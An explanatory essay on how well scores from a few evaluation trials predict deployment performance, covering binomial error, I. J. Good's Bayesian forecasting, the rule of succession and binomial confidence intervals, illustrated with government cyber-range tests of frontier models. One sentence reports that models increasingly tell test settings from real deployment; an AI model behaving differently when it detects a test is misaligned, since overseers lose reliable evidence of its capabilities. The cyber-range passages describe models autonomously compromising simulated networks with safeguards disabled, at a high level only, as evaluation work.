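# How far a score from a few evaluation trials predicts performance in deployment

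## What an evaluation score estimates and what deployment asks

In an AI evaluation, researchers give a system one or more tasks under controlled conditions and score the outcome. Developers use evaluations to help decide whether to release a model, and governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone carry out, for example, a cyberattack. The score is usually a percentage, and when the tasks are long and expensive to run, it may be based on ten runs or fewer. Readers still tend to assume that a system that succeeded in 30% of its test runs will succeed about 30% of the time in deployment.

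Estimating a system's long-run success rate on a task from ten runs of that task is a problem in elementary statistics. Predicting performance in deployment from that rate is harder, because deployment performance depends on which tasks people bring to the system, how often, and under what conditions, and the test runs contain little information about any of these.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

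In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done even once.

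Each attempt was one autonomous run with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a language model reads and writes. AISI had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. Only a complete takeover counted as a success. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, across the ten attempts, so a scoring rule with partial credit would have more than doubled the headline figure on the same runs.

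A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The earlier version had never completed Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Cost is part of the reason for running as few as ten trials. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs on a set of shorter tasks cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. A full evaluation costs more because it needs many tasks and several repeats of each. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that on a harder simulation AISI built later, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

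### The binomial model

One model attempted the same task ten times with the same budget and succeeded three times. A language model's outputs vary with the random sampling of tokens, small differences in how hardware carries out the computation, and chance events in the test environment. Evaluators often treat the model as if it were a fixed function that returns one answer per question, a habit that *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* criticises.

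The standard way to describe such results starts from the trial: one run of a system on one task, scored as success or failure. Write p for the success probability, the unknown long-run share of successes if the trials went on for ever under fixed conditions. If every trial has the same p, and the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the others, then the chance of exactly k successes in n trials is

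P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k).

This is the binomial distribution. The fraction in front counts the orders in which k successes and n − k failures can occur, and the rest is the probability of any one such order. For three successes in ten trials there are 120 orders. Several quite different values of p make that result unremarkable:

| True success probability p | Chance of exactly 3 successes in 10 trials |
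|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7% |
| 0.2 | 20.1% |
| 0.3 | 26.7% |
| 0.4 | 21.5% |
| 0.5 | 11.7% |
| 0.6 | 4.2% |

The value 0.3 fits best and is the usual point estimate, a single number used to estimate the unknown p. It does not fit much better than 0.2 or 0.4, though, and even 0.5 would produce three successes about one time in nine.

A more compact measure of the same looseness is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and p over many repetitions of the whole ten-trial experiment. Score each trial as 1 or 0. A single trial then has variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent trials add up, so the number of successes in n trials has variance np(1 − p), and dividing the count by n to get a percentage leaves a standard error of

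√(p(1 − p)/n).

Because p is unknown, the point estimate takes its place in practice. For 3 successes in 10 trials, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/10) = 0.145, or about 14 percentage points. If p were 0.3, a fresh set of ten trials would yield two, three or four successes 70% of the time. The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many trials. Forty trials would reduce it to about 7 points, and a thousand to 1.4. Confidence intervals express the same uncertainty as a range, calculated by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. With as few as ten trials, the choice of procedure matters.

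The increase from 3 successes in April to 6 in May could be due to chance. The gap between the two scores is 30 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 21. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in twenty attempts between them, chance would split the nine at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time. AISI's view that the newer checkpoint is stronger therefore depends a good deal on the Cooling Tower results. By the same reasoning, the matching scores of GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos version are weak evidence that the two models are equally capable. In its work on token budgets, AISI says its samples are too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

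Both of the model's assumptions can fail. If one server fault ruins four of ten attempts, for example, the attempts are not independent, and together they carry less information than the formula implies. Nor is p constant if conditions differ between runs, especially the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. The same model on the same task can therefore have a p near zero at 10 million tokens and near 0.3 at 100 million, and an average over runs at both budgets would not estimate p at either one. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, accordingly treats a score as a function of expenditure.

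Even counting the trials takes judgement. In AISI's later simulation, an infrastructure fault cut short one run of GPT-6 Astra. The model succeeded in all 11 completed runs, or in 11 of 12 if the interrupted run counts as a failure. Excluding that run is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the model, but someone forecasting the performance of a service whose infrastructure also fails might want to include it.

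### Four readings of "30%"

METR notes that a score may mean the probability of completing a single task or the share of tasks completed. Deployment adds two more possible meanings, and people switch between all four without noticing.

Taken narrowly, 30% estimates how often the April version of Mythos Preview would finish The Last Ones with 100 million tokens and no defenders. The ten attempts measure this rate directly, so the error is random scatter, about 14 points under the binomial model. An evaluator could reduce it by running as many more attempts as the budget allowed. But hardly anyone needs to know this rate, since nobody will deploy a model against The Last Ones.

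A reader may instead take 30% as the average success rate over a pool of similar tasks, such as all the small, poorly defended networks that AISI might have built. This introduces a new error from the choice of task. Ten attempts at one network sample only one task from the pool, so a thousand more attempts at The Last Ones would not reduce this error. The error may well be large, since success rates varied widely between tasks. The April version of Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, which are self-contained puzzles in breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden string, but 30% of the time on The Last Ones and 0% on Cooling Tower. The Cooling Tower result is itself hard to interpret. The test is about industrial control systems, but the model got stuck in its ordinary office-computing sections, so AISI declined to conclude that the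 model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

To estimate average success over a pool of tasks, evaluators spread their trials across many tasks. In one comparison, AISI averaged success over 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. These 350 trials are not independent, because attempts at the same task resemble each other more than attempts at different tasks do. AISI's *Optimal stopping* calls such data nested because runs are grouped within tasks, and tasks within a combination of model and settings. Even large collections contain few long tasks. Only six tasks in AISI's collection of short cyber tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and AISI warns that a bigger sample could move its estimates for long tasks in either direction.

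The third reading is the one most people have in mind: average success over the tasks that the system meets in use. Let w_j be the share of real use that falls on tasks of type j, and q_j the success probability on that type under real conditions. The quantity is then

q = w_1q_1 + w_2q_2 + … ,

and both sets of numbers can differ from those in the test. The weights differ because people do not choose their tasks in the proportions that evaluators do. The probabilities differ because real conditions do. Researchers call such a difference between test and deployment distribution shift. AISI guards against overreading when it spells out one of its own estimates, tying it to "our testing setup", to a token limit and to tasks similar to those in its collection.

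AISI's later simulation, "Zero Energy", shows how wide this gap can be even when evaluators have tried to make a test realistic. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the models as the public uses them. Help Net Security lists other ways the test differed from an attack on a typical company: no security staff responded to the intrusion, one Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons, and there were no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British enterprise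 networks on their own. He gave no percentage for that share, and one cannot be derived from twelve successes out of twelve in the simulation.

A model's behaviour may also change between testing and deployment. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, which makes testing before release less reliable.

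Finally, someone planning for consequences wants to know how many completed tasks, or how many break-ins, to expect from a given volume of use. With N independent uses at success probability q, the expected number is Nq, with a standard deviation of √(Nq(1 − q)) due to chance. If N = 1,000 and q = 0.3, the expected count is 300, with a standard deviation of about 14. But if q is estimated only from a ten-trial score, its standard error is about 14.5 percentage points, and an error of that size shifts the expected count by about 145. At high volume, chance variation is small relative to the expected count, and uncertainty about q matters much more. N is also uncertain. For harmful uses, this can be the largest source of uncertainty, since N depends on how many people try, whether they can get access to the model and whom they target.

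Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities* records an argument that reasons from deployment outcomes back to test scores. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release brought no cyber catastrophe, and they took this as a reason to discount the alarm over Mythos. The lack of a catastrophe is evidence against reading the test scores as a forecast of imminent disaster, but it is much weaker evidence about the success rate. A low success rate would lead to few catastrophes, but so would a high success rate combined with few serious attempts, effective safeguards or well-defended targets.

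### Random and systematic error

Random error is the part of a score's error that varies between repetitions of the test and averages out as trials accumulate. Systematic error, or bias, shifts every repetition in the same direction, so adding trials does not reduce it.

For example, Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. But AISI had misconfigured the range's router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Every run had this advantage, so another hundred runs on the same router would make the score look more reliable without bringing it closer to the models' success rate when they have to break in from outside. Fixing this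 requires changing the test itself, which AISI plans to do in the next version.

The two kinds of error combine in a simple formula. Suppose a system succeeds with probability 0.30 in the test and 0.10 in use. As a forecast of the rate in use, the score from n trials has a typical (root-mean-square) error of

√(0.20² + 0.30 × 0.70/n).

With ten trials, the error is 25 percentage points. It falls to 21 with a hundred trials and 20 with a thousand, and stays there however many more are run. In this invented case, a hundredfold increase in testing reduces the error by only 5 points, and the money would have been better spent on finding out how deployment differs from the test.

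This limits what efficient sampling can achieve. AISI has released a tool that stops an evaluation once the estimate is precise or stable enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores. Stopping early is sensible because each additional run reduces random error by less than the one before. But the stopping rule depends only on the spread of the results, so it would not detect a misconfigured router, which does not widen that spread.

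The score on The Last Ones has systematic errors in opposite directions. The model was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that a larger token budget would have raised its performance further, so 3 of 10 is probably too low for an attacker willing to spend more. The same score is too high for an attack on a well-protected company, because the test had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for triggering security alerts. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. AISI concluded that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

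## I. J. Good's argument that an observed frequency is not a belief

Assume for now that a test has no systematic error, and that the next run will use the same task, budget and scoring. If a system has succeeded in 3 of 10 trials, the plug-in forecast, which treats the point estimate as the true success probability, gives it a 30% chance of succeeding in the eleventh. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) argued that this is the wrong way to arrive at a forecast, even when the number is about right.

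I. J. Good was a British mathematician who worked at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, partly as the main statistician in teams led by Alan Turing and others. *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) calls him a pioneer of Bayesian statistics, in which one gives each hypothesis a probability before seeing the evidence and revises it afterwards.

Good uses "probability" to mean a reasonable degree of belief, held by a particular person on particular evidence. He reserves "chance" for a success probability that does not depend on the outcomes of other trials, which is p in the binomial model. This p depends on the system and the task, and it can differ from the probability that a forecaster should give to success on the next trial. The two are equal if the forecaster knows p, but ten trials are too few to determine it.

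### The premises

After one trial, the observed frequency is either 0 or 1, so a person who adopted it as a belief would be certain that the next trial would have the same result. Good takes this case to show that it would be irrational to expect the frequency in a sample to equal the probability exactly. Someone who rejects the plug-in forecast after one trial but accepts it after ten needs a reason to trust it then, because the formula m/n (successes divided by trials) doesn't specify how many trials are enough.

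Good adds that people normally base decisions on what they really believe, which means on their final probabilities. His "initial" and "final" probabilities are what statisticians now call the prior and the posterior. By Bayes' theorem, the final odds on a hypothesis are the initial odds multiplied by a factor, which is how many times more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a biologist gives a plausible hypothesis an initial probability of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. An experiment with a factor of 20 raises the odds to 20 to 19, slightly better than even. But Good observes that very few scientists would accept a theory based on superstition even if its first experiment yielded a factor of 1,000. If they judged by the factor alone, they would accept the superstition before the biologist's hypothesis.

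The initial probabilities matter most when there is little data. Good thought that samples in economics and sociology were usually large enough to make these probabilities unimportant, but that samples in many biological experiments were too small. A sample of ten runs of an AI system on a simulated network is closer to the biological case, so the initial probabilities matter there too.

Good also argues that a theoretical justification for a statistical rule should, if possible, hold for small samples. Some statisticians had justified a rule by showing that it works well as the sample grows. But a large sample also removes the main difficulty with Bayes' theorem, which is that people can state their initial probabilities only roughly. Working well in large samples is therefore no reason to prefer such a rule to Bayes' theorem. This is a reason to compare the methods on small samples, but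 it does not show which does better there. Good accepts that a theoretically weaker rule can still be worth using because it saves work.

### From beliefs about p to a forecast

By Good's theorem T24, the right probability for the next trial is the mean of the forecaster's probability distribution over p, rather than m/n.

To derive it, imagine a population of N members, of which M count as successes. Someone draws members at random and puts each one back. The chance of success on any draw is M/N, but the forecaster does not know M and has only a probability P(M) for each possible value. The probability that M has a given value and the next draw succeeds is P(M) × M/N. These cases exclude one another, so their probabilities add up:

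P(next success) = Σ P(M) · M/N.

The sum is the mean of M/N and need not be a value that p could take. For example, someone might be sure that a system either always solves a task or never does, and think the two equally likely. They should then give success on the next trial a probability of one half, even though they are certain that p is not one half.

The results of the trials come in through Bayes' theorem. After m successes in n trials, the forecaster multiplies the initial probability of each M by (M/N)^m · (1 − M/N)^(n−m) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a large population, M/N can be treated as a continuous variable x with initial density f(x). The probability of success on the next trial is then

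∫ f(x) x^(m+1) (1 − x)^(n−m) dx ÷ ∫ f(x) x^m (1 − x)^(n−m) dx,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The simplest choice of prior is the uniform one, f(x) = 1, which treats all values of p as equally likely at the start. Since ∫ x^a (1 − x)^b dx = a! b!/(a + b + 1)!, the ratio becomes

[(m + 1)! (n − m)!/(n + 2)!] ÷ [m! (n − m)!/(n + 1)!] = (m + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains that it requires independent trials with the same unknown p, and a uniform prior on p. Thomas Bayes had argued that this prior was the right one for complete ignorance, but he seems to have had doubts. According to *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*, these doubts may be part of why his paper did not appear in his lifetime.

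| Result so far | Plug-in forecast for the next trial | Rule of succession |
|---|---|---|
| No trials | undefined | 1/2 = 50% |
| 1 success in 1 | 100% | 2/3 = 67% |
| 3 successes in 10 | 30% | 4/12 = 33% |
| 10 successes in 10 | 100% | 11/12 = 92% |

For 3 successes in 10, the two forecasts differ by about three percentage points, much less than the standard error of 14 points. Choosing one over the other would rarely change a decision about whether to run the system once more. The disagreement is more serious at the extremes. After a perfect score, for example, the plug-in forecast gives failure a probability of zero.

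### A run of successes

After 10 successes in 10 trials, the rule of succession gives the eleventh trial a probability of 11/12. If that trial succeeds, the record becomes 11 out of 11 and the probability for the twelfth rises to 12/13. The probability that the next eleven trials all succeed is

11/12 × 12/13 × … × 21/22 = 11/22 = 1/2,

because all the numbers in between cancel. Good states the general result: after n successes in n trials, there is a probability of one half that the next n + 1 will all succeed. The plug-in forecast for the same run is certainty, since 1 multiplied by itself is still 1.

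By the same result, someone who starts from a uniform prior and sees GPT-6.2 Astra succeed in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy should assign a 50% probability to at least one failure in another 13 runs.

Raising 11/12 to the eleventh power, which gives 38%, would also be a mistake. That calculation keeps the forecast at 11/12 for every trial in the run, but each further success is evidence that p is high and should raise the forecast for the next trial.

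More generally, after n successes and no failures, the next k trials all succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After 10 successes, the probability that the next 990 uses all succeed is 11/1,001, or 1.1%. Zabell (1989) writes that when the philosopher C. D. Broad published this formula in 1918, it seemed a serious setback to Laplace's programme to justify induction by probability, because a generalisation about a whole population stays improbable until someone has examined a large part of it. Good's later book, *The Estimation of Probabilities* (1965), credits Broad with the result, but Zabell found it in a Swiss paper of 1799.

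The 1.1% depends heavily on the prior, which is what the forecaster believed before seeing the ten successes. A uniform density gives zero probability to the hypothesis that p is exactly 1. Suppose the forecaster instead starts with a probability of one half that the system never fails at this task, and spreads the other half uniformly. Ten successes in a row raise the probability that it never fails to 11/12, and the probability of 990 further successes is then about 92% instead of 1.1%. This prior may be more sensible for a deterministic program on a fixed input, but it is harder to defend for a language model whose outputs vary from run to run.

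### Twenty correct guesses

In Good's example, a man who may have extrasensory perception tries to guess the results of coin spins. If he has no such power, his probability p of guessing a spin correctly is 1/2. If he has it, Good assumes that p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1/2 and 1. The initial odds that he has the power are 10^−10, or ten billion to one against. He then guesses 20 spins out of 20 correctly.

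For a given p, this record is (2p)^20 times more probable than it would be by luck. Averaged over the assumed range of p, the factor in favour of extrasensory perception is

∫ (2p)^20 · 2 dp = (2^21 − 1)/21 ≈ 100,000,

with p running from 1/2 to 1. The final odds are therefore about 10^−5, still 100,000 to one against. By T24, the probability that the next guess is correct is the average over both hypotheses, which comes to 0.500005. The rule of succession would give 95% and the plug-in forecast 100%. On these assumptions the man would need 38 correct guesses in a row before extrasensory perception became more likely than not.

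The example shows that a perfect record need not produce a confident forecast, but it works only because Good rules out cheating. If an investigator had initially put the odds at 1,000 to one against a trick that always succeeds, twenty correct guesses would change them to about 1,000 to one in favour, because that run is about a million times more probable with such a trick than by luck. The investigator should then expect the next guess to be right. Good similarly argues elsewhere in the book that when the only explanation that fits the facts is extremely improbable, this is itself evidence that someone has overlooked another one. Evaluators have reason to look for the equivalent of a trick when a system's score is perfect, as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy shows.

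Few questions about AI systems start from odds as long as ten billion to one. Good says the initial probability is usually less extreme, and suggests that a scientist asking whether cosmic rays affect mutation in flies could reasonably start anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99. Luck is also a poor explanation for success on a long task. Someone guessing coin tosses is right half the time without any ability, but a model would not complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones by chance. Three complete takeovers in ten attempts are strong evidence that p is well above zero, even for someone who had thought the model could not do the task.

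### Beliefs known only within limits

Good chose the figure of 10^−10 for convenience. Elsewhere in the book he gives only a range for the initial odds, from 10^−20 to 10^−3, which he found by imagining experimental results and asking how far each would convince him. Multiplying both ends by the factor of 100,000 gives final odds between 10^−15 and about 100 to 1 in favour. Even with exact arithmetic, then, the probability that the next guess is correct could be anywhere between 50% and 95%.

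Good regards it as normal for a person's probabilities to be imprecise. His theory starts from comparisons, in which a person believes one thing more strongly than another. The person arrives at numbers by comparing a belief with, say, the belief that they will draw a particular card from a well-shuffled pack. Such comparisons may justify the judgement that a probability lies between 1/2 and 3/4. Good doubts that it is ever reasonable to judge that a probability is precisely 1/2, and when he writes such an equation he means that the value is close enough for the purpose. A person can still use Bayes' theorem with a wide range of initial probabilities, but the result is less informative.

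The forecast of exactly 1/3 after 3 successes in 10 is therefore an idealisation too, because it assumes an exactly uniform prior, and hardly anyone's beliefs about an AI system are exactly uniform. Replacing 30% with 33.3% corrects one mistake, but treating 33.3% as *the* probability is still a smaller mistake of the same kind.

### Objections

A follower of R. A. Fisher or Jerzy Neyman, the leading non-Bayesian statisticians of the time, could object that neither offered an estimate as a belief. Fisher's maximum likelihood method selects the value of p that makes the observed data most probable, which is 0.3 for 3 successes in 10. He did not claim to derive the method from probability theory. Neyman's confidence intervals carry a guarantee about repeated samples, not about the one at hand. Good paraphrases the instructions as requiring a statistician to assert that the value lies in the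 interval but "refuse to answer" when asked whether they believe it.

The objection is fair to Fisher and Neyman, and Good warns against underestimating such methods, since their results are indisputable and often need little calculation. But it does not justify using the observed frequency as a forecast. Someone who reads "3 out of 10" and plans for a 30% success rate has formed a belief, and neither Fisher's principle nor Neyman's procedure was meant to supply one. Taking the maximum-likelihood value as the forecast is also a technical slip. With a uniform prior, 0.3 is the most probable value of p, but the forecast under T24 is the mean, which is 1/3 because the distribution stretches further above 0.3 than below it.

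Another objection is that people with different priors make different forecasts from the same ten trials, and the differences can be large. A convenient choice of prior, the beta distribution, is equivalent to having already seen *a* successes and *b* failures, and it changes the rule of succession to (*m* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*). After 3 successes in 10 trials, a sceptic whose prior is worth 1 success and 9 failures forecasts 4/20, or 20%, while an enthusiast whose prior is worth 9 successes and 1 failure forecasts 12/20, or 60%.

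Good grants that biologists will disagree in this way, but he denies that leaving out the prior resolves the disagreement. Scientists who reject the superstition despite its factor of 1,000 are using their initial beliefs, whether or not the published analysis mentions them. Good recommends that authors state their initial probabilities, because a paper that omits them only looks objective and may lead outsiders to think a hypothesis more probable than its author does. Methods without priors also involve choices. Good cites the statistician E. S. Pearson, who found that different starting assumptions could give very different probabilities even for a two-by-two table.

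The plug-in forecast is the beta formula with a and b both equal to zero. The corresponding prior puts most of its weight near p = 0 and p = 1, as if the system almost certainly either always succeeds or always fails. That is why a single success in one trial produces a forecast of 100%. Few evaluators who understood this prior would choose it.

Good returned to the choice of prior in *The Estimation of Probabilities*. Urquhart (2005), in *2 problems in the foundations of statistics*, summarises the book's account of how Laplace proposed the uniform prior in 1774 and the actuaries G. F. Hardy, in 1889, and Lidstone, in 1920, suggested the more flexible beta family. Good's book extends the method to trials with more than two possible outcomes, using Dirichlet distributions. Good was also relaxed about rough methods. *Speaking Stata* quotes his remark that "we make no mockery of honest adhockery"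 in a discussion of fixes such as adding 1/2 to a count of zero.

Good largely agrees that enough data will settle the dispute. As n grows, the function x^m (1 − x)^(n−m) develops a sharp peak at m/n, and the forecast approaches m/n for any prior that gives reasonable weight to values near the peak. With 300 successes in 1,000 trials, the sceptic's forecast is 29.8% and the enthusiast's is 30.6%, but this convergence is little help to an evaluator who can run only ten trials.

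Even a thousand trials may not justify using the observed frequency as a forecast if the prior is strong. Good imagines a coin that lands heads 540 times in 1,000 spins and asks whether anyone would then put the probability of heads on the next spin between 0.51 and 0.57. His approximate formula for the coin-guessing experiment also applies here. It gives a factor of only about 2 in favour of a coin biased towards heads over a fair one, if the biased coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere from 1/2 to 1. Ordinary coins are very rarely noticeably biased, so the sensible forecast stays close to one half.

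### Where a single number is enough

T24 leaves one good use for a point estimate. A person forecasting one more trial under the same conditions needs only the mean of the posterior distribution. The spread around that mean does not affect the probability of success on that trial or the fair odds for a bet on it. The mean also gives the expected number of successes in a longer series, because expectations add.

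A single estimate of the success rate p is not enough to forecast several trials together. Suppose a system has succeeded in 3 of 10 trials, and we want the probability that it will succeed in all of the next four. The plug-in forecast is 0.3^4, or 0.8%. With a uniform prior, the correct forecast is the mean of p^4, which is 2.6% by a formula in one of Good's exercises. The same exercise gives an unbiased estimate of p^k, meaning one whose average over repeated samples equals the true value. An unbiased estimate can still be absurd for a particular sample. Here it gives four successes in a row a probability of exactly zero, because the sample contains only three successes.

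Raising the posterior mean to the fourth power does not work either. It gives (1/3)^4, or 1.2%, which would be about right after 333 successes in 1,000 trials. The rule of succession also gives exactly 1/3 for the next trial after that record, so one should give the same odds on a single run with either record. But four successes in a row are about twice as likely after the ten-trial record, because ten trials leave a larger chance that p is much higher than 1/3.

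## Confidence intervals when there are few trials

Evaluators usually express the uncertainty in a score as a 95% confidence interval. For 3 successes in 10 trials, three common formulas give intervals of 2% to 58%, 11% to 60% and 7% to 65%. The first formula is the most widely used, but with samples this small, its intervals miss the true value much more often than the intended 5% of the time.

### What the 95% refers to

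A confidence interval comes from a rule that assigns a range to every possible result. Ten trials can end in anything from 0 to 10 successes, so the rule is a list of eleven ranges. If the true success probability p is 0.3, the rule's coverage is the probability that the trials produce a result whose range contains 0.3. A 95% rule should have coverage of about 95% whatever the value of p.

The 95% is therefore how often the rule's range would contain p over many repetitions of the experiment. Once the trials have produced 3 successes, there is only one range, say 11% to 60%, and p is either inside it or outside. This does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being inside, although people commonly read the interval that way. That claim requires a credible interval, which is computed from a posterior distribution and so depends on a prior.

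A rule can have 95% coverage without justifying 95% confidence in each interval it produces. Suppose we ignore the trials and roll a twenty-sided die. If we roll a 1, we report an interval containing no values, and otherwise we report 0% to 100%. This rule has exactly 95% coverage for every p, but after the roll we know whether the reported interval contains p. A useful interval needs good coverage, but it must also be reasonably narrow and respond sensibly to the data.

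Even a good interval depends on the binomial model and makes no allowance for systematic error.

### Three formulas

The Wald interval is the familiar "plus or minus" range,

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share of successes and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. A normally distributed quantity lands within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. For 3 of 10, the standard error is 0.145, so the interval is 0.3 ± 0.284, or 1.6% to 58.4%.

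The formula is weak because it estimates the spread from the same few trials as the score. If all ten trials succeed, p̂(1 − p̂) is 1 × 0, so the standard error is zero and the interval is the single point 100%. Ten failures likewise give exactly 0%. Such an interval implies that p is known exactly, but a system with a true success probability of 80% would succeed in all ten trials about 11% of the time. When the score is near 0% or 100%, the interval can also include impossible values. For example, one success in ten gives −9% to 29%.

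Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from p̂. It contains every p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 3 successes in 10 trials, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or 10.8% to 60.3%. The interval extends further above 30% than below it because the standard error is larger for values of p near one half. The standard error is about 10 percentage points at the lower end and 15 at the upper end.

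Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the value of p at which three or more successes in ten would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which three or fewer would:

Σ (k = 3 to 10) [10!/(k!(10 − k)!)] p_L^k (1 − p_L)^(10−k) = 0.025,

Σ (k = 0 to 3) [10!/(k!(10 − k)!)] p_U^k (1 − p_U)^(10−k) = 0.025.

The solutions are 6.7% and 65.2%. For 10 of 10, the lower end solves p^10 = 0.025, which gives 69%.

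| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |

For a record without a single success, a shortcut called the rule of three gives a similar upper limit of about 30%.

### How often each interval is right

With ten trials, anyone can calculate coverage exactly by adding up the binomial probabilities of the results whose intervals contain p.

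| True p | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 93% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 98% | 98% |

The Wald interval's coverage is below the nominal level at every value in the table. It is also erratic, dropping from 93% at p = 0.28 to 79% at p = 0.29. This drop occurs because the interval for one success in ten ends at 0.286, so it contains 0.28 but not 0.29, and one success occurs about one time in seven at either value. Such jumps are unavoidable when only a few results are possible, but they are smaller with better formulas.

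More trials do not reliably fix the Wald interval's poor coverage. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that when the true rate p is 0.5, the 95% Wald interval covers it 89.1% of the time at 10 trials, 95.1% at 17, 90.4% at 18 and 91.9% at 40. When p is 0.2, coverage is better at 30 trials than at 98. For rare events, the sudden drops come at higher trial counts and are larger. When p is 0.005, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and falls to 79.2% at 592.

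The Wald interval's coverage can be too low even when the interval meets the usual textbook condition, which is that np and n(1 − p), the expected numbers of successes and failures, are both at least 5. With 40 trials and p = 0.5, both numbers are 20, but the 95% interval's coverage is only 91.9%. Evaluators also can't check the condition, because they don't know p. Raising the confidence level doesn't solve the problem. With 20 trials, the 99% Wald interval's coverage averages 88.3% across values of p and never reaches 99%.

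For 40 trials or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the very similar Jeffreys interval, which comes from a Bayesian calculation. For larger samples they prefer the simpler Agresti-Coull interval, which at the 95% level amounts to adding two successes and two failures and then applying the Wald formula. With this method, 3 successes in 10 trials become 5 in 14, which gives an interval of 11% to 61%, almost the same as Wilson.

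An interval can have better coverage than the Wald interval and still be shorter. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that most of the alternatives they studied are shorter on average than the Wald interval unless p is near 0 or 1. For 3 successes in 10 trials, the Wilson interval is 50 percentage points wide and the Wald interval 57. The Wald interval is badly positioned here, extending too far towards 0 and not far enough towards 1.

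The choice between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals depends on what the interval is for. Wilson's coverage is close to 95% on average but falls below it for some values of p, including 0.3. Clopper-Pearson's coverage is always at least 95%, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary. The extra width may be acceptable when someone wants an upper limit on a dangerous capability.

### The dispute over language-model evaluations

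Language-model developers long published benchmark scores without error bars. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who worked at Anthropic, urged them to borrow methods from other experimental sciences. He treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, hypothetical population of questions, so the score estimates average success over that population. He recommends reporting a standard error based on the central limit theorem and a 95% interval extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. When each question is marked right or wrong, this is essentially the Wald interval. He recommends larger, "clustered" standard errors for questions that come in related groups.

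Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, replied that many benchmarks are too small for the central limit theorem (CLT). Questions that test advanced abilities are expensive because experts must write them. At the time, the AIME mathematics competition supplied 15 problems, MLE-bench had 75 machine-learning competitions, and some of FrontierMath's 23 categories had fewer than three problems. Large benchmarks often consist of small sub-tasks that need separate analysis.

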